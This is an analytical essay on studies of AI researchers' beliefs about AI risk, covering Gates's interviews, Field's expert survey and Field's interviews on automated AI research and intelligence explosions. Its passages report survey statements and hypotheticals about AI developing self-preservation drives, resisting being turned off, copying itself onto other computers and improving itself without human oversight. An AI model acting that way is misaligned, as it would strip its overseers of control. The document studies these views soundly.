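The published transcripts include details that these categories can hide. In *Interview with cvgig* (2022), Gates talks to a computational neuroscientist who thinks general AI is more than 50 years away. The neuroscientist grants that AI is improving exponentially but points out that "the beginning of any form of saturating function is an exponential". They also say that people barely understand how their best systems work, and that any one of the many steps still needed could go wrong. If society collapses in the next 50 years, they think climate change, a pandemic or nuclear war is a more likely cause than AI.

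The neuroscientist responds to the alignment argument with "Oh, I completely agree," but for a somewhat different reason from Russell's. The neuroscientist mainly doubts that a society or a company could ever agree on what it wants, and goes on to talk about governments and corporations that abuse people, while Russell worries that designers will fail to write down everything they want. When Gates objects that aligning an AI with even one person might be hard, the neuroscientist agrees with that too. The tags show only that this person found the argument valid.

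The interviewee's reply to the memo story is more mixed. They say that the danger depends on the objective, and that it seems ridiculous to give a robot CEO the goal of maximising profit instead of people's happiness. But they also say that simple objectives produce "pathological consequences" in large, complex systems. The reply is partly an objection and partly a statement of the problem, so it isn't obvious which tag it should get.

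Gates then asks what it would take for the interviewee to work on preventing such risks. The interviewee would want to be convinced that the field was heading towards an existential risk in the next few years, and adds, "You don't have to convince me too much". The interviewee says people who understand these algorithms have "in some sense a duty" to stand up to such problems if they appear. For now, though, the interviewee says, "I have my own interests and priorities", and calls the problem "something to get to eventually".

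The forecast, the agreement and the inaction are reasonably consistent. If general AI is more than 50 years away, someone can accept that it would be dangerous and still leave the problem for later, as long as the solution won't take 50 years to find. The duty the interviewee describes also applies only if the danger becomes apparent.

Two other remarks fit together less well. Early in the interview, the neuroscientist hoped to be contributing in some sense to a benign form of general AI. Later, they said one reason they weren't more concerned was that their field isn't really contributing to the problem. Both could be true if the benign kind of AI is different enough from the dangerous kind. Neither Gates nor the neuroscientist raised this question, and Gates agreed that computational neuroscience was unlikely to add much to the danger.

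Gates also did not press hard on the interviewee's choice of work, remarking that technical safety work is important and adding, "am I working in technical AI safety? Nope."

### From accepting the arguments to working on them

Gates asked about alignment work in many ways, for example whether people would do anything in their research about the risks they saw. *Interviews* counts 55 people who were asked or otherwise responded, 13 of whom were potentially interested in alignment research. Three others were already doing it. All three worked in academia, expected AGI within 50 years and accepted both arguments.

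Nearly all of the 13 wanted something first. They would need to learn more about the problem, or to have a specific research question or some incentive to take it on. The others gave reasons of several kinds:

- It was not their problem to deal with, because they had other priorities, interests, skills or positions.
- They would need to see examples of the risk in current systems.
- They were not at the forefront of the relevant research, so they would be a poor fit.

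The team sorted 35 people into the "no" group. At least five of them had said yes but meant present-day safety, such as making systems more robust.

Taken at face value, accepting the alignment argument made almost no difference to whether researchers wanted to work on alignment. Of the 37 people who accepted the argument and whose interest the team could classify, 12 (32%) were interested in working on alignment or already doing so. Of the 13 who never accepted it, 4 (31%) were interested.

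Selection could explain this. To avoid frustrating people, Gates tended not to ask the question if they had rejected the arguments or thought AGI would never come. About two thirds of the people who never accepted the alignment argument have no answer on record, compared with one third of those who accepted it. The 13 sceptics who answered were probably the friendlier ones, and if Gates had asked all the sceptics, their share would probably have been lower.

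Even so, 25 of the 37 people who accepted the argument did not want to work on the problem, or at least not on the long-term version of it. This is a clear gap between belief and conduct, but it isn't means-end incoherence, because none of these people had said that they intended to reduce the risk. Any one person can coherently answer "not my problem", but the field has a problem if everyone does. Gates described roughly that situation, with far more people making AI more capable than making it safe.

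The later researchers expected AGI to arrive, the less interested they seemed to be in alignment work. Nobody who said AGI would never come was interested, but only five people who said this have an answer on record.

### Did the interviews change anyone's mind?

Towards the end, Gates asked some interviewees whether they had changed their mind about anything. Of the 58 whose answers were recorded, 24 (41%) said they had. The share among all 97 interviewees is certainly lower, because Gates mostly asked the question in later interviews and avoided it with people who seemed very unlikely to have changed their minds, especially frustrated ones. If none of the other 39 had changed their minds, the share would be 25%.

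The transcripts offer a check that doesn't depend on self-report. Of the 30 people who said at some point that AGI would never come, 9 also gave a date for it. Four said more than 200 years, three said 50 to 200 and two said less than 50. The team checked four of the nine and found that the date came later in the conversation, which suggests that those people had moved towards expecting AGI. The other five might have moved the other way or not had a settled view. Any changes of mind here were about whether AGI is coming, and they need not have altered anyone's view of the danger.

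At the end of July, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees. The email left out the 11 who had agreed in advance to publication, since its other purpose was to ask permission to share transcripts. It asked two yes-or-no questions about the interview, and 82 people replied:

| Question | Yes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Did it have a lasting effect on your beliefs? | 42 | 51% |
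| Did it cause you to take any new actions in your work? | 12 | 15% |

A 95% response rate is excellent, so the people who didn't reply can hardly have distorted these figures. Their meaning is the weak point.

A reported "lasting effect" could mean more concern about AI, less concern, or neither. A researcher could truthfully report one after later finding a convincing reply to the memo story, or after simply learning that a field called AI alignment exists, which only 41% of interviewees had heard of. The team's breakdown makes it hard to read the 51% as growing concern. Of the people who had accepted the alignment argument in the interview, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with roughly 60% of those who had not. Some of the latter may have accepted the argument later, or they may just have found the conversation interesting. Seven of the 19 people who had said they did not change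 their mind during the interview also reported a lasting effect.

The question about new actions is a little better, since people usually know whether they have done something. Of the 47 people who had accepted the alignment argument, 9 reported a new action, compared with 2 of the other 33. But reading a paper would count as much as starting a new project. Oddly, none of the people who had expressed interest in alignment research reported a new action, while a quarter of those in the "no" group did. If the 11 interested people who replied had been as likely to act as the "no" group, the chance that none would report a new action was about 4%. That could be bad luck, given how many comparisons the team made, or people may often express interest near the end of a pleasant conversation just to be polite.

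The study also had no control group. In the months between the interviews and the email, new language models and image generators were changing many researchers' expectations of AI. To answer the email, people had to separate the effect of one conversation from everything else they had seen, which is hard. The email also came from the same project as their friendly interviewer. To measure the interview's effect, Gates would have needed to ask for risk estimates before and after it, and to ask the same of a similar group who weren't interviewed.

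One interviewee's later career shows how little can be inferred without that comparison. David Duvenaud, a machine learning researcher at the University of Toronto, was one of two people who let the project publish their interviews under their names. *Interview with David Duvenaud* (2022) records his conversation with Gates on 2 February 2022. Duvenaud's CV shows that he led a team at Anthropic working on alignment evaluations from June 2023 to October 2024. Nothing connects the interview to that work, and he may well have been heading toward it already.

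Even if the interviews did change minds, the interviewer might have mattered more than the arguments. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates compares the interviews to therapy, where the relationship between two people affects how open they are, and suspects that the interviewer has to seem like a member of the field. The interviewer's friendliness and post at Stanford probably helped.

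### Trying to predict who would be receptive

Gates wanted to know whether someone planning such a conversation could predict how it would go, and spent more than 40 hours comparing the interviewees' backgrounds and beliefs with the outcomes.

People at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments, with a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people, the strongest link with any background factor. Those who accepted the arguments also tended to have a higher *h-index*, which measures how much a researcher has published and how often others cite it. This counts against the idea that only marginal researchers take AI risk seriously. Researchers in reinforcement learning and statistical inference seemed relatively sympathetic and those in computer vision less so, though Gates called the subfield data chaotic and did not trust most of it. People who had already heard of AI safety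 were slightly more likely to accept the arguments.

Age made little difference to who accepted them. Gates had expected established researchers to be harder to persuade, because they have more developed views of the world.

Any of these patterns could be luck. The team tested more than 350 pairings of background traits with answers and did not correct for the number of tests. About 18 pairings would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance alone. Seventeen passed in one version of the analysis, and 26 passed in another that classified people's subfields differently. The link with university rank is one of the stronger results, but the strongest of 350 chance results would look about as strong.

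Nothing known beforehand, including a person's timeline and their view of the arguments, reliably predicted the outcomes Gates cared about most, which were lasting effects and new actions. The one good predictor was whether people said at the end of the interview that they had changed their mind, which had a correlation of 0.49 with reporting a lasting effect months later. This is some evidence that people weren't just being polite when they said so, but it can't help anyone decide whom to interview.

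## A survey of 111 experts on beliefs and knowledge of safety ideas

Gates's interviews showed which objections researchers raise, but not how those objections go together or whether the people who raise them know the ideas they are rejecting. Severin Field, a fellow of the ERA:AI programme in Cambridge, studied both questions in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, published in February 2025. He had the language model Claude pick out the main objections from 42 of the interviews and turned the top nine into statements for people to rate.

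### The questionnaire and who answered it

Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 of them (about 10%) responded. Most of the people he wrote to had published at NeurIPS. He also contacted about 100 PhD students, about 20 of his LinkedIn connections and the safety researchers in his own fellowship. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from that fellowship.

Respondents first reported how well they knew eight technical terms. They then rated the nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), read a short text and rated the statements again. Field counted an AI system as AGI if it could outdo the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A system could meet this standard without being able to fold laundry, which HLMI requires. A system with the abilities of a well-educated adult would fall far short of Field's standard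 for AGI.

These are the answers before the reading, with each group's average rating:

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or in future, may have welfare that people should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
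| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always just turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
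| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The averages in this table seem to come from fewer than 111 people. Every average for the safety researchers is a whole number divided by seven, every average for industry is a whole number divided by 14, and the averages for the whole sample fit a total of 83 people. With only seven safety researchers, one person switching from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" would move the group's average by more than half a point. The answers are also nearly two years old, if not older, and experts' views on how far away AGI is have probably changed the most since then.

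### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

Field describes two sets of correlated beliefs among the answers. In the first, "AI as controllable tool", future AIs will have no goals of their own, people can always turn them off, and catastrophic risks are overstated. In the second, "AI as uncontrollable agent", advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. His diagram of these links connects two answers only if their correlation was statistically significant and at least 0.25 in size.

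These correlations are good evidence that researchers' beliefs about AI fit together, because they are the ones we would expect if the beliefs were consistent. Someone who thinks AI will have no drives of its own should expect the off switch to work and find talk of catastrophe exaggerated. Neither conclusion follows if AI will try to preserve itself. People who agree with every statement can't explain the whole pattern, because they would produce only positive correlations, and Field also found negative ones.

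Field also reports a strong correlation between how serious people thought the risk was and when they wanted AGI built. Asked when people should build it, 23% chose as fast as possible, 28% soon, 42% eventually but not soon, and 7% never. The "soon" group rated the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 for the "never" group, which had only about six people. Three quarters of the safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon", and none chose "never".

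The group averages mostly follow the same pattern, with an exception. Academics and people in industry were almost as ready as safety researchers to expect self-preservation drives, but differed from them much more on whether people could still turn the system off. So the typical sceptic in this sample may doubt that instrumental convergence would lead AI to defeat the people in charge, rather than reject the idea itself.

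On average, the 14 people in industry leaned slightly towards agreeing both that future AIs will have no drives of their own and that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop some. These views nearly contradict each other, but the group may have split into two camps, and "sufficiently advanced" AIs could be much further off than the "future AIs" in the other statement.

Field grouped statements rather than people, so many respondents could combine beliefs from both viewpoints. A correlation of 0.25 means that one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. O'Donovan and colleagues report that Luye Bao's team sorted AI scientists by how they saw risks and benefits, and found five groups. Besides the large group that saw high risks and high benefits and the positive one, 29% had ambiguous views, 10% were sceptical about AI and almost nobody was indifferent.

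Field reports no probabilities of catastrophe, although *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites him for the claim that experts form two polarised camps, one that thinks catastrophe has a low probability and one that thinks it has a high probability. Someone in his tool cluster might put the risk at 5%, because people can still do terrible damage with a tool.

Field compares the divide to a distinction drawn by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Researchers who take an *engineering* approach to AI safety start from existing systems and ask which of their problems will get worse, while those who take a *philosophical* approach think about the limiting case of very advanced systems. If this distinction explains the divide, many respondents may have coherent beliefs but be imagining different kinds of systems. People can nearly always turn off a program that sorts photographs,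 but they would find it much harder to turn off a system that had copied itself onto thousands of other people's computers.

### Too far away to worry about, but a reason for concern

The totals contain one apparent conflict. Of Field's respondents, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. By the overlap formula, at least

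42 + 77 − 100 = 19%

agreed with both, which is about 16 of the 83 people.

The true overlap is probably larger. If the two answers had been unrelated, 32% (0.42 × 0.77) would have agreed with both. Their correlation was −0.24, which would lower the figure to around 27%. On that estimate, more than half of those who thought AGI was too far away to worry about still wanted researchers to be concerned about catastrophe.

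This is coherent if the catastrophe doesn't have to come from AGI, and the statement about researchers' concern doesn't mention AGI. Several respondents took that view when Field asked them for the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One said it was the idea that the risk "stems from rogue AI" rather than from slow harms that accumulate, such as fake news, inequality, and autonomous weapons that lead to more military confrontation. Another was more worried about "evil corporations". A third thought neural networks could never produce AGI but said people could certainly use AI tools where they don't belong, for example by letting a neural model control a vehicle directly. Most of the worries that O'Donovan and colleagues collected were also about what people do with AI.

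A separate survey suggests that many AI researchers are both doubtful about AGI and cautious about AI. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, and 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly. If the same people answered both questions, at least 53% held both views.

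The two statements in Field's survey may also be about different people's duties. A passenger can reasonably think that a plane crash isn't worth worrying about and still want aircraft engineers to be concerned about crashes. A computer vision researcher might likewise think AGI is too distant for her to worry about, but expect the people who build the most powerful systems to keep the danger in mind. "Concerned" is also a mild word, so respondents can agree with it without committing to much.

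The combination is hard to defend only for someone who thinks that AGI is the only source of catastrophic risk, that it is too far away for anyone to worry about, and that researchers should worry about it now. Some of the 16 or more people may believe all three, but their ratings can't show whether they do. Field would have had to ask which catastrophes they had in mind.

Another pair of totals implies that at least 20% of respondents agreed both that catastrophic risks are generally overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. These views can be consistent, since a researcher who puts the risk at 5% and often hears famous people put it at 50% should agree with both.

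### Did the sceptics just not know the arguments?

Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with its premises. To test how well the experts knew the research, he asked them about four safety terms: the alignment problem, instrumental convergence, *scalable oversight* (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) and *coherent extrapolated volition* (the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed). He also asked about four terms from ordinary machine learning.

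At least 37% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, not only 21% as the abstract states. In Field's results, 21% knew the term well or knew a fair amount about it, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The remaining 16% must have known a little. The share who had heard of it is higher than 37% if anyone in the 63% chose "heard of it".

Even the corrected figure should be compared with how well the same sample knew a standard machine learning term. Of these respondents, 43% had at most heard of *empirical risk minimisation*, which means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data. Most of machine learning does roughly this, so many of these people must have been doing it without knowing its name. Similarly, 51% expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence,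 so at least 14% accepted something very close to the idea without knowing the term.

Field then correlated knowledge of the terms with the beliefs in his two clusters:

| How well people knew | AIs will be tools | Risks are overstated | Can always turn AIs off | Self-preservation drives will emerge | Researchers should be concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.12 | 0.04 | −0.06 |
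| Scalable oversight | −0.18 | −0.21 | −0.25 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Instrumental convergence | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.30 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

People who knew the specialised terms were somewhat less likely to hold the tool beliefs. But knowing the terms was almost unrelated to whether they thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, the survey's most direct question about concern. Field's claim that the least concerned people were also the least familiar with safety ideas is based mainly on the other columns.

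The correlations in those columns are weak. The correlation between instrumental convergence and the view that risks are overstated is −0.23, so one answer accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other (the square of the correlation). With 83 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.42 to −0.02.

Field also seems to overstate the statistical significance of his results. He marks a correlation of 0.17 as significant, but that would require about 134 respondents, and the survey had only 111. Perhaps he counted each person's ratings before and after the reading as if they came from two people.

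The differences look larger in his percentages, but these describe very few people. Of those who knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others. That is about 5 of 17 people, and it would have been 7 at the others' rate. The difference was larger for scalable oversight. Of those who knew it, 15%, or about 3 people, thought it would always be possible to turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others.

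Even if the links between knowledge of safety ideas and concern about AI are real, the survey doesn't show which causes the other. Learning about instrumental convergence might make people take the risk more seriously, and Field's advice to establish "clear conceptual foundations" in the field assumes something like this. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, and people who find the subject silly will rarely learn its vocabulary. *The Economics of p(doom)* goes further than the data allow when it reports that Field showed that experts disagree partly because of their exposure to safety ideas. The same doubt applies to the AI Impacts data, in which researchers who had thought more about advanced AI were more worried and, as *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* reports, more in favour of prioritising safety.

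The way Field recruited people could also have created much of the correlation. The seven or so safety researchers rated the "overstated" statement about 1.7 points lower than everyone else. If they also scored two points higher on knowledge of instrumental convergence, that would produce a correlation of roughly −0.16 across the sample, even if knowledge of the term was unrelated to the ratings among the other 76 people. Most of the safety researchers came from a safety fellowship, so it is not surprising that they were both worried and well informed.

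Agreement that AGI is too far away to worry about had a correlation of 0.28 with knowing *Markov random fields*, a fairly advanced way of modelling how each of many variables depends on its neighbours. Its correlation with knowing instrumental convergence was only −0.14, which was not significant. If weak correlations like these showed that scepticism comes from ignorance of safety research, they would be at least as good evidence that worry about AGI comes from ignorance of machine learning. Both correlations could have more mundane explanations. For instance, older researchers may know more about Markov random fields because the method was popular before deep learning took over, and they may expect slower progress for unrelated reasons.

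Some of the sceptics understood what they were disagreeing with. One wrote that "Intelligence and Autonomy are orthogonal", meaning that a system can have a lot of one without the other, and also wrote that current language models have no objectives of their own. This is the tool reply to Russell's argument, and learning the term "instrumental convergence" would probably not do much to change this respondent's mind. A respondent on the other side complained that critics assume everyone who warns of catastrophe is talking only about language models. Those critics might benefit from a better explanation of the argument.

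### Four texts and 87 readers

The reading was a small experiment in persuasion. Survey software assigned each respondent at random to one of four texts:

- an excerpt from Russell's essay "Of Myths and Moonshine"
- "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a famous warning that is mostly about other technologies
- part of *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a vivid and emotional scenario of the near future
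- a *Wired* article by Will Knight about blocking malicious uses of AI, which does not mention AGI or existential risk and served as the control

Of the 111 respondents, 87 continued the survey after the reading. Field found that they then agreed a little less that catastrophic risks are overstated and a little more that researchers should be concerned about them. Neither these shifts nor the differences between texts were statistically significant. Readers rated Russell's excerpt the most plausible and convincing, but it did not clearly change more minds than the article about malicious use.

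One reader complained that a text extrapolated from growth in computing power, just as some people once used Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, to predict human-level intelligence. Another pointed out that the same reasoning would eventually give transistors smaller than the smallest physically meaningful length. A third saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Russell's argument doesn't depend on the forecasts or the style that these readers objected to.

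Field takes the small shifts as evidence that the two viewpoints are robust, and suggests that people may be defensive or find it hard to update their beliefs. That could be true, but his experiment was too small to show it. The textbook chapter *How big a sample do I need?* describes a researcher who found no significant effect in a study with 10 families in each group, although earlier work had found one. The most likely explanation is that the effect is fairly small and she needed many more families.

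A rule of thumb shows how large an effect Field could have detected. Let d be the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely answers are spread). To have an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16 / d² people.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. In *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, Lehr (1992) recommended memorising the result for rough estimates of sample size.

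With 87 readers and four texts, each text had about 22 readers. Turning the rule around gives

d ≈ √(16 / 22) ≈ 0.85.

The standard deviation for "catastrophic risks are overstated" was 1.19, so 0.85 of it is about one point on the five-point scale. One text would have had to leave its readers a whole point away from another text's readers, for example at "disagree" instead of "neutral". That is a large effect for a five-minute reading. If the true difference had been half a standard deviation, which researchers conventionally call medium, Field would have had only a little over a one-in-three chance of finding it.

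Asking everyone the same questions before and after the reading helps somewhat, because it removes initial differences between people. The spread of the changes is √(2 × (1 − r)) times the spread of the answers, where r is the correlation between people's first and second answers. If r is 0.8, which is plausible when people answer the same question twice within a few minutes, this factor is about 0.63, and the smallest difference between two texts that Field could reliably detect falls from 0.85 to about 0.54 standard deviations. If r is only 0.5, the factor is 1 and measuring changes doesn't help.

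Field could have detected a smaller shift by comparing all 87 people's answers before and after reading, regardless of which text they read. With r at 0.8, a shift of about a quarter of a point would probably have shown up. So the experiment counts against the idea that a short reading produces a large change in most experts. But a shift measured this way might not come from the texts, because answering the same questions twice can change the answers, as it did for McGuire's students. Only a comparison with the *Wired* group could separate the effect of the texts from the effect of answering twice, and that group had about 22 people.

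The 24 people who dropped out are another problem. If researchers who got Aschenbrenner's scenario were more likely to dismiss what they read and quit than those who got a news article, the remaining groups would no longer be comparable.

A study would have to be much larger to detect differences between the four texts. The CBU statistics Wiki's *A quick guide to choice of sample sizes for Cohen's effect sizes* gives 66 people per group for a medium difference, or 264 for four texts, and 402 per group for a small difference of 0.2 standard deviations, or 1,608 for four texts. Field would not have had enough readers to find a small difference even if everyone he emailed had answered.

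## Interviews with 25 researchers on AI that automates AI research

For his next study, Field talked to far fewer people, but for 40 to 60 minutes each. He interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, mainly about the prospect of AI taking over AI researchers' work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) report the interviews in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*.

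### The strongest form of expecting impact

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes Good's reason for expecting an "intelligence explosion": designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines.

An explosion doesn't quite follow, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Suppose AI takes a year to double in capability, on some agreed measure, and each later doubling takes r times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

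1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r) years.

If r is 0.8, ten doublings (a factor of about 1,000) take 4.5 years, and any number of further doublings would fit into the next six months unless physical limits stopped them. If r is 1.2, ten doublings take 26 years. Two researchers could therefore agree about the first year and still disagree about whether an explosion will follow.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues for a low r. Once AI can do the research, companies could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, and better software would improve AI on the chips they already own. The main objection is that experiments also need computing power. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five company researchers considered a scenario in which 30 digital copies, each thinking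 30 times faster than a human, replace each employee. Even with 900 times as much thinking, computing power for experiments would probably be a bottleneck.

If the consistency argument works against anyone, it should work against someone who expects an explosion soon, because she can't use most of the replies to Russell's argument. She can't say that powerful AI is too far off to worry about. She also can't rely much on slow adoption, since an AI company can use an automated researcher itself without waiting for anyone else to reorganise. And people would have little time to learn from accidents. She could still believe that AI will do what people ask, or that automated researchers will solve the alignment problem, as some people in the field hope (Fortune, 2026).

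### Choosing, questioning and coding

Field and his co-authors invited 182 researchers. Seven of the 25 who accepted had written papers on AI-assisted research or on intelligence explosions, for or against. Eight came from workshops on subjects such as self-improving models at the 2024 NeurIPS and ICLR conferences. The other ten came through recommendations and through contacts from ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, the safety research programme that funded the study. Field asked early interviewees to suggest people who might disagree with them.

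Seven interviewees worked at frontier AI companies, defined as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and four others had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, including five PhD students and three professors, from universities such as Stanford, Princeton and UC Berkeley. Three worked elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits.

The 14 main questions covered how AI would speed up AI research, whether an intelligence explosion would follow, what companies would do with systems that automate AI research, and which risks and remedies the interviewees saw. Field defined these systems loosely, as AI able to "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models, so people could easily expect them without expecting an intelligence explosion.

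Field alone read the transcripts and worked out the themes, so nobody knows how often another reader would have disagreed. The team had the language model Claude sort people into categories for the charts, one transcript at a time, and let it answer "unsure".

In the study's best-known result, Field and colleagues report that 20 of the 25 researchers identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. But Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, read the study's chart as showing only 14 who called it a serious or primary risk. Both counts are a majority, and the chart's only other category is "minimal concern", so the remaining 5 or 11 researchers were largely unworried. Field had also asked directly what risks would arise from automated research, so the interviewees didn't need to be as worried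 to mention one as the people who answered the UCL survey's open question.

### Agreement about the path, not the explosion

Most interviewees expected AI to progress over the next few years from a tool that makes programmers faster, to a collaborator that handles parts of a project, and finally to a system that runs whole research cycles by itself. A professor in China said that at that last stage companies "will try to remove the humans, by all means".

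| View | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| AI will progress from coding to doing research autonomously | 17 of 25 |
| Scaling trends will continue until AI matches human AI researchers | 12 of the 21 who clearly addressed this |
| Computing power could limit or change the path | 11 of 25 |
| Having research ideas is a different ability from carrying them out | 15 of 25 |
| Technical constraints make explosive growth doubtful | 16 of 25 |
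| Automated AI research amplifies other AI risks | 18 of 25 |
| AI will outpace people's ability to understand or control it | 17 of 25 |

Most of these figures count transcripts in which the subject came up, so they may understate how many people would have agreed if asked.

The researchers who distinguished between coming up with ideas and carrying them out usually expected ideas to be harder to automate. A PhD student argued that nobody can tell in advance which ideas will change a field, and that models learn what is typical rather than exceptional. Two others thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to pick out the good ones.

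Only two interviewees clearly dismissed the premise that AI could improve itself recursively. In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, an essay on the interviews, Field (2026) writes that the contested part is "recursive", not "self-improvement". In terms of the arithmetic above, most interviewees disagreed about r.

Many researchers who doubted explosive growth were still worried about automated research. If 20 people named automated research as a top risk and 16 doubted explosive growth, at least 20 + 16 − 25 = 11 did both. With Bodkin and colleagues' lower count, at least 5 did. Unlike the puzzling respondents in the earlier surveys, who expected a transformation without fearing a catastrophe, these researchers feared automated research even though they doubted it would take its most extreme form.

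Their position is coherent, because the most common worry could come true without an intelligence explosion. One interviewee at a nonprofit said of automated research, "It just speeds up other threat models." Suppose it meant that AI that could help terrorists make a pathogen arrived in three years instead of six. Governments would have half as long to prepare, even if progress then slowed down.

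The study's abstract lists concentration of power among the most frequent concerns, but it came up in only six transcripts. One former company researcher feared that whoever automated research first would gain permanent control over AI's future.

### Company researchers and academics

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through incremental improvements. Academics more often thought it would take conceptual breakthroughs, and most of the people with minimal concern were academics. All seven company researchers reported regular discussions of the subject at work. One was impressed that the company's leaders raised their worries openly and encouraged staff to think about them. A PhD student said that someone who brought it up in a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

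There were exceptions. One professor said, "I don't see any obstacle" to automating the work of a PhD student. A company researcher thought self-improvement was "much more gradual" than the sudden start people imagine.

The groups are also small, with seven company researchers and nine academics. Even if six of the company researchers and four of the academics had seen a clear path, random samples from two populations with identical views would differ by at least that much about one time in seven. The interviewees' accounts of their workplaces are better evidence of a divide than the counts, especially since people on both sides described it.

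In his essay, Field lists three explanations that they gave:

- People who believe in the technology leave universities for AI companies.
- People inside the companies have watched progress beat expectations again and again.
- Companies answer to investors, who reward exaggeration, rather than to academic reviewers.

The first explanation implies that company researchers held their views before they joined, and the second implies that the job changed their minds. Field would have had to interview the same people before and after they changed jobs to tell these apart. The four who had left frontier companies had mixed views on how clear the path was, which is consistent with both explanations.

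Some interviewees also blamed academic culture. One professor said that in academia, "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". Such a culture would make academics sceptical of an explosion regardless of the evidence, just as share options might make company researchers believe in one.

### Did believers in an explosion want stronger safeguards?

Field and colleagues did not compare each person's view of an intelligence explosion with the safeguards that person supported, so their study can't show directly whether believers wanted more protection than sceptics did. The indirect evidence is mixed.

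Differences by affiliation suggest that researchers' beliefs about AI's impact and its dangers fit together to some extent. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth and less worried about automated research, which is consistent if they think the dangerous version of it is unlikely. Researchers who expected companies to keep their best research systems to themselves were also more likely to worry about oversight and the lack of outside scrutiny.

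Field's essay describes two independent dimensions, one running from sceptics to believers in recursive improvement beyond human level, and the other from optimists to pessimists about how it would turn out. If the two were independent, knowing whether a researcher believed in recursive improvement wouldn't help predict whether she expected it to go badly. The optimists among the believers thought people could still set the goals and enjoy faster science and better medicine. The pessimists thought that once research went better without human oversight, companies would have a strong incentive to remove it. Field gives no counts for the four combinations of views, so "independent" probably means only that all of them occurred or seemed possible.

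An optimistic believer can still call automated research a severe risk, just as a net optimist in the AI Impacts surveys could give extinction a 5% chance.

Belief in an intelligence explosion might also predict little about support for safeguards because even sceptics see enough risk to want them. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) describes a conversation between Ege Erdil, who gives an explosion before 2029 a chance of about 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who gives it more than 50%. The two researchers agreed that either figure is high enough to demand a serious plan. Two people's views don't establish what the field thinks, but they show that a weak link between researchers' forecasts and the policies they support need not mean that their beliefs are incoherent.

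The study numbers its quotations by participant, so readers can compare what a few individuals said about dangers and policy. Participant 25, the nonprofit researcher who said automation speeds up other threats, also called secret internal use "a big risk factor" because outsiders would have less information. This participant preferred mandatory reporting to hard limits, which fits that concern because reporting would give outsiders more information.

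Participant 4, who works at a frontier company, opposed fixed limits because reaching one might turn out to be "not that big of a deal". This position is also coherent, but it depends on doubting that reaching the chosen limit would be dangerous.

### Red lines, reporting and secrecy

Field defined a *red line* for the interviewees as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if anyone crosses it. He asked some of them about a red line proposed by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, under which no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

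The interviewees were divided on red lines, and even supporters saw problems. The most fundamental was how to define a red line. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger but is hard to measure, and a ban on it, taken literally, might even cover a compiler, an ordinary program that optimises other programs. A score on a particular coding test is easy to measure, but an AI could exceed it harmlessly or become dangerous without reaching it.

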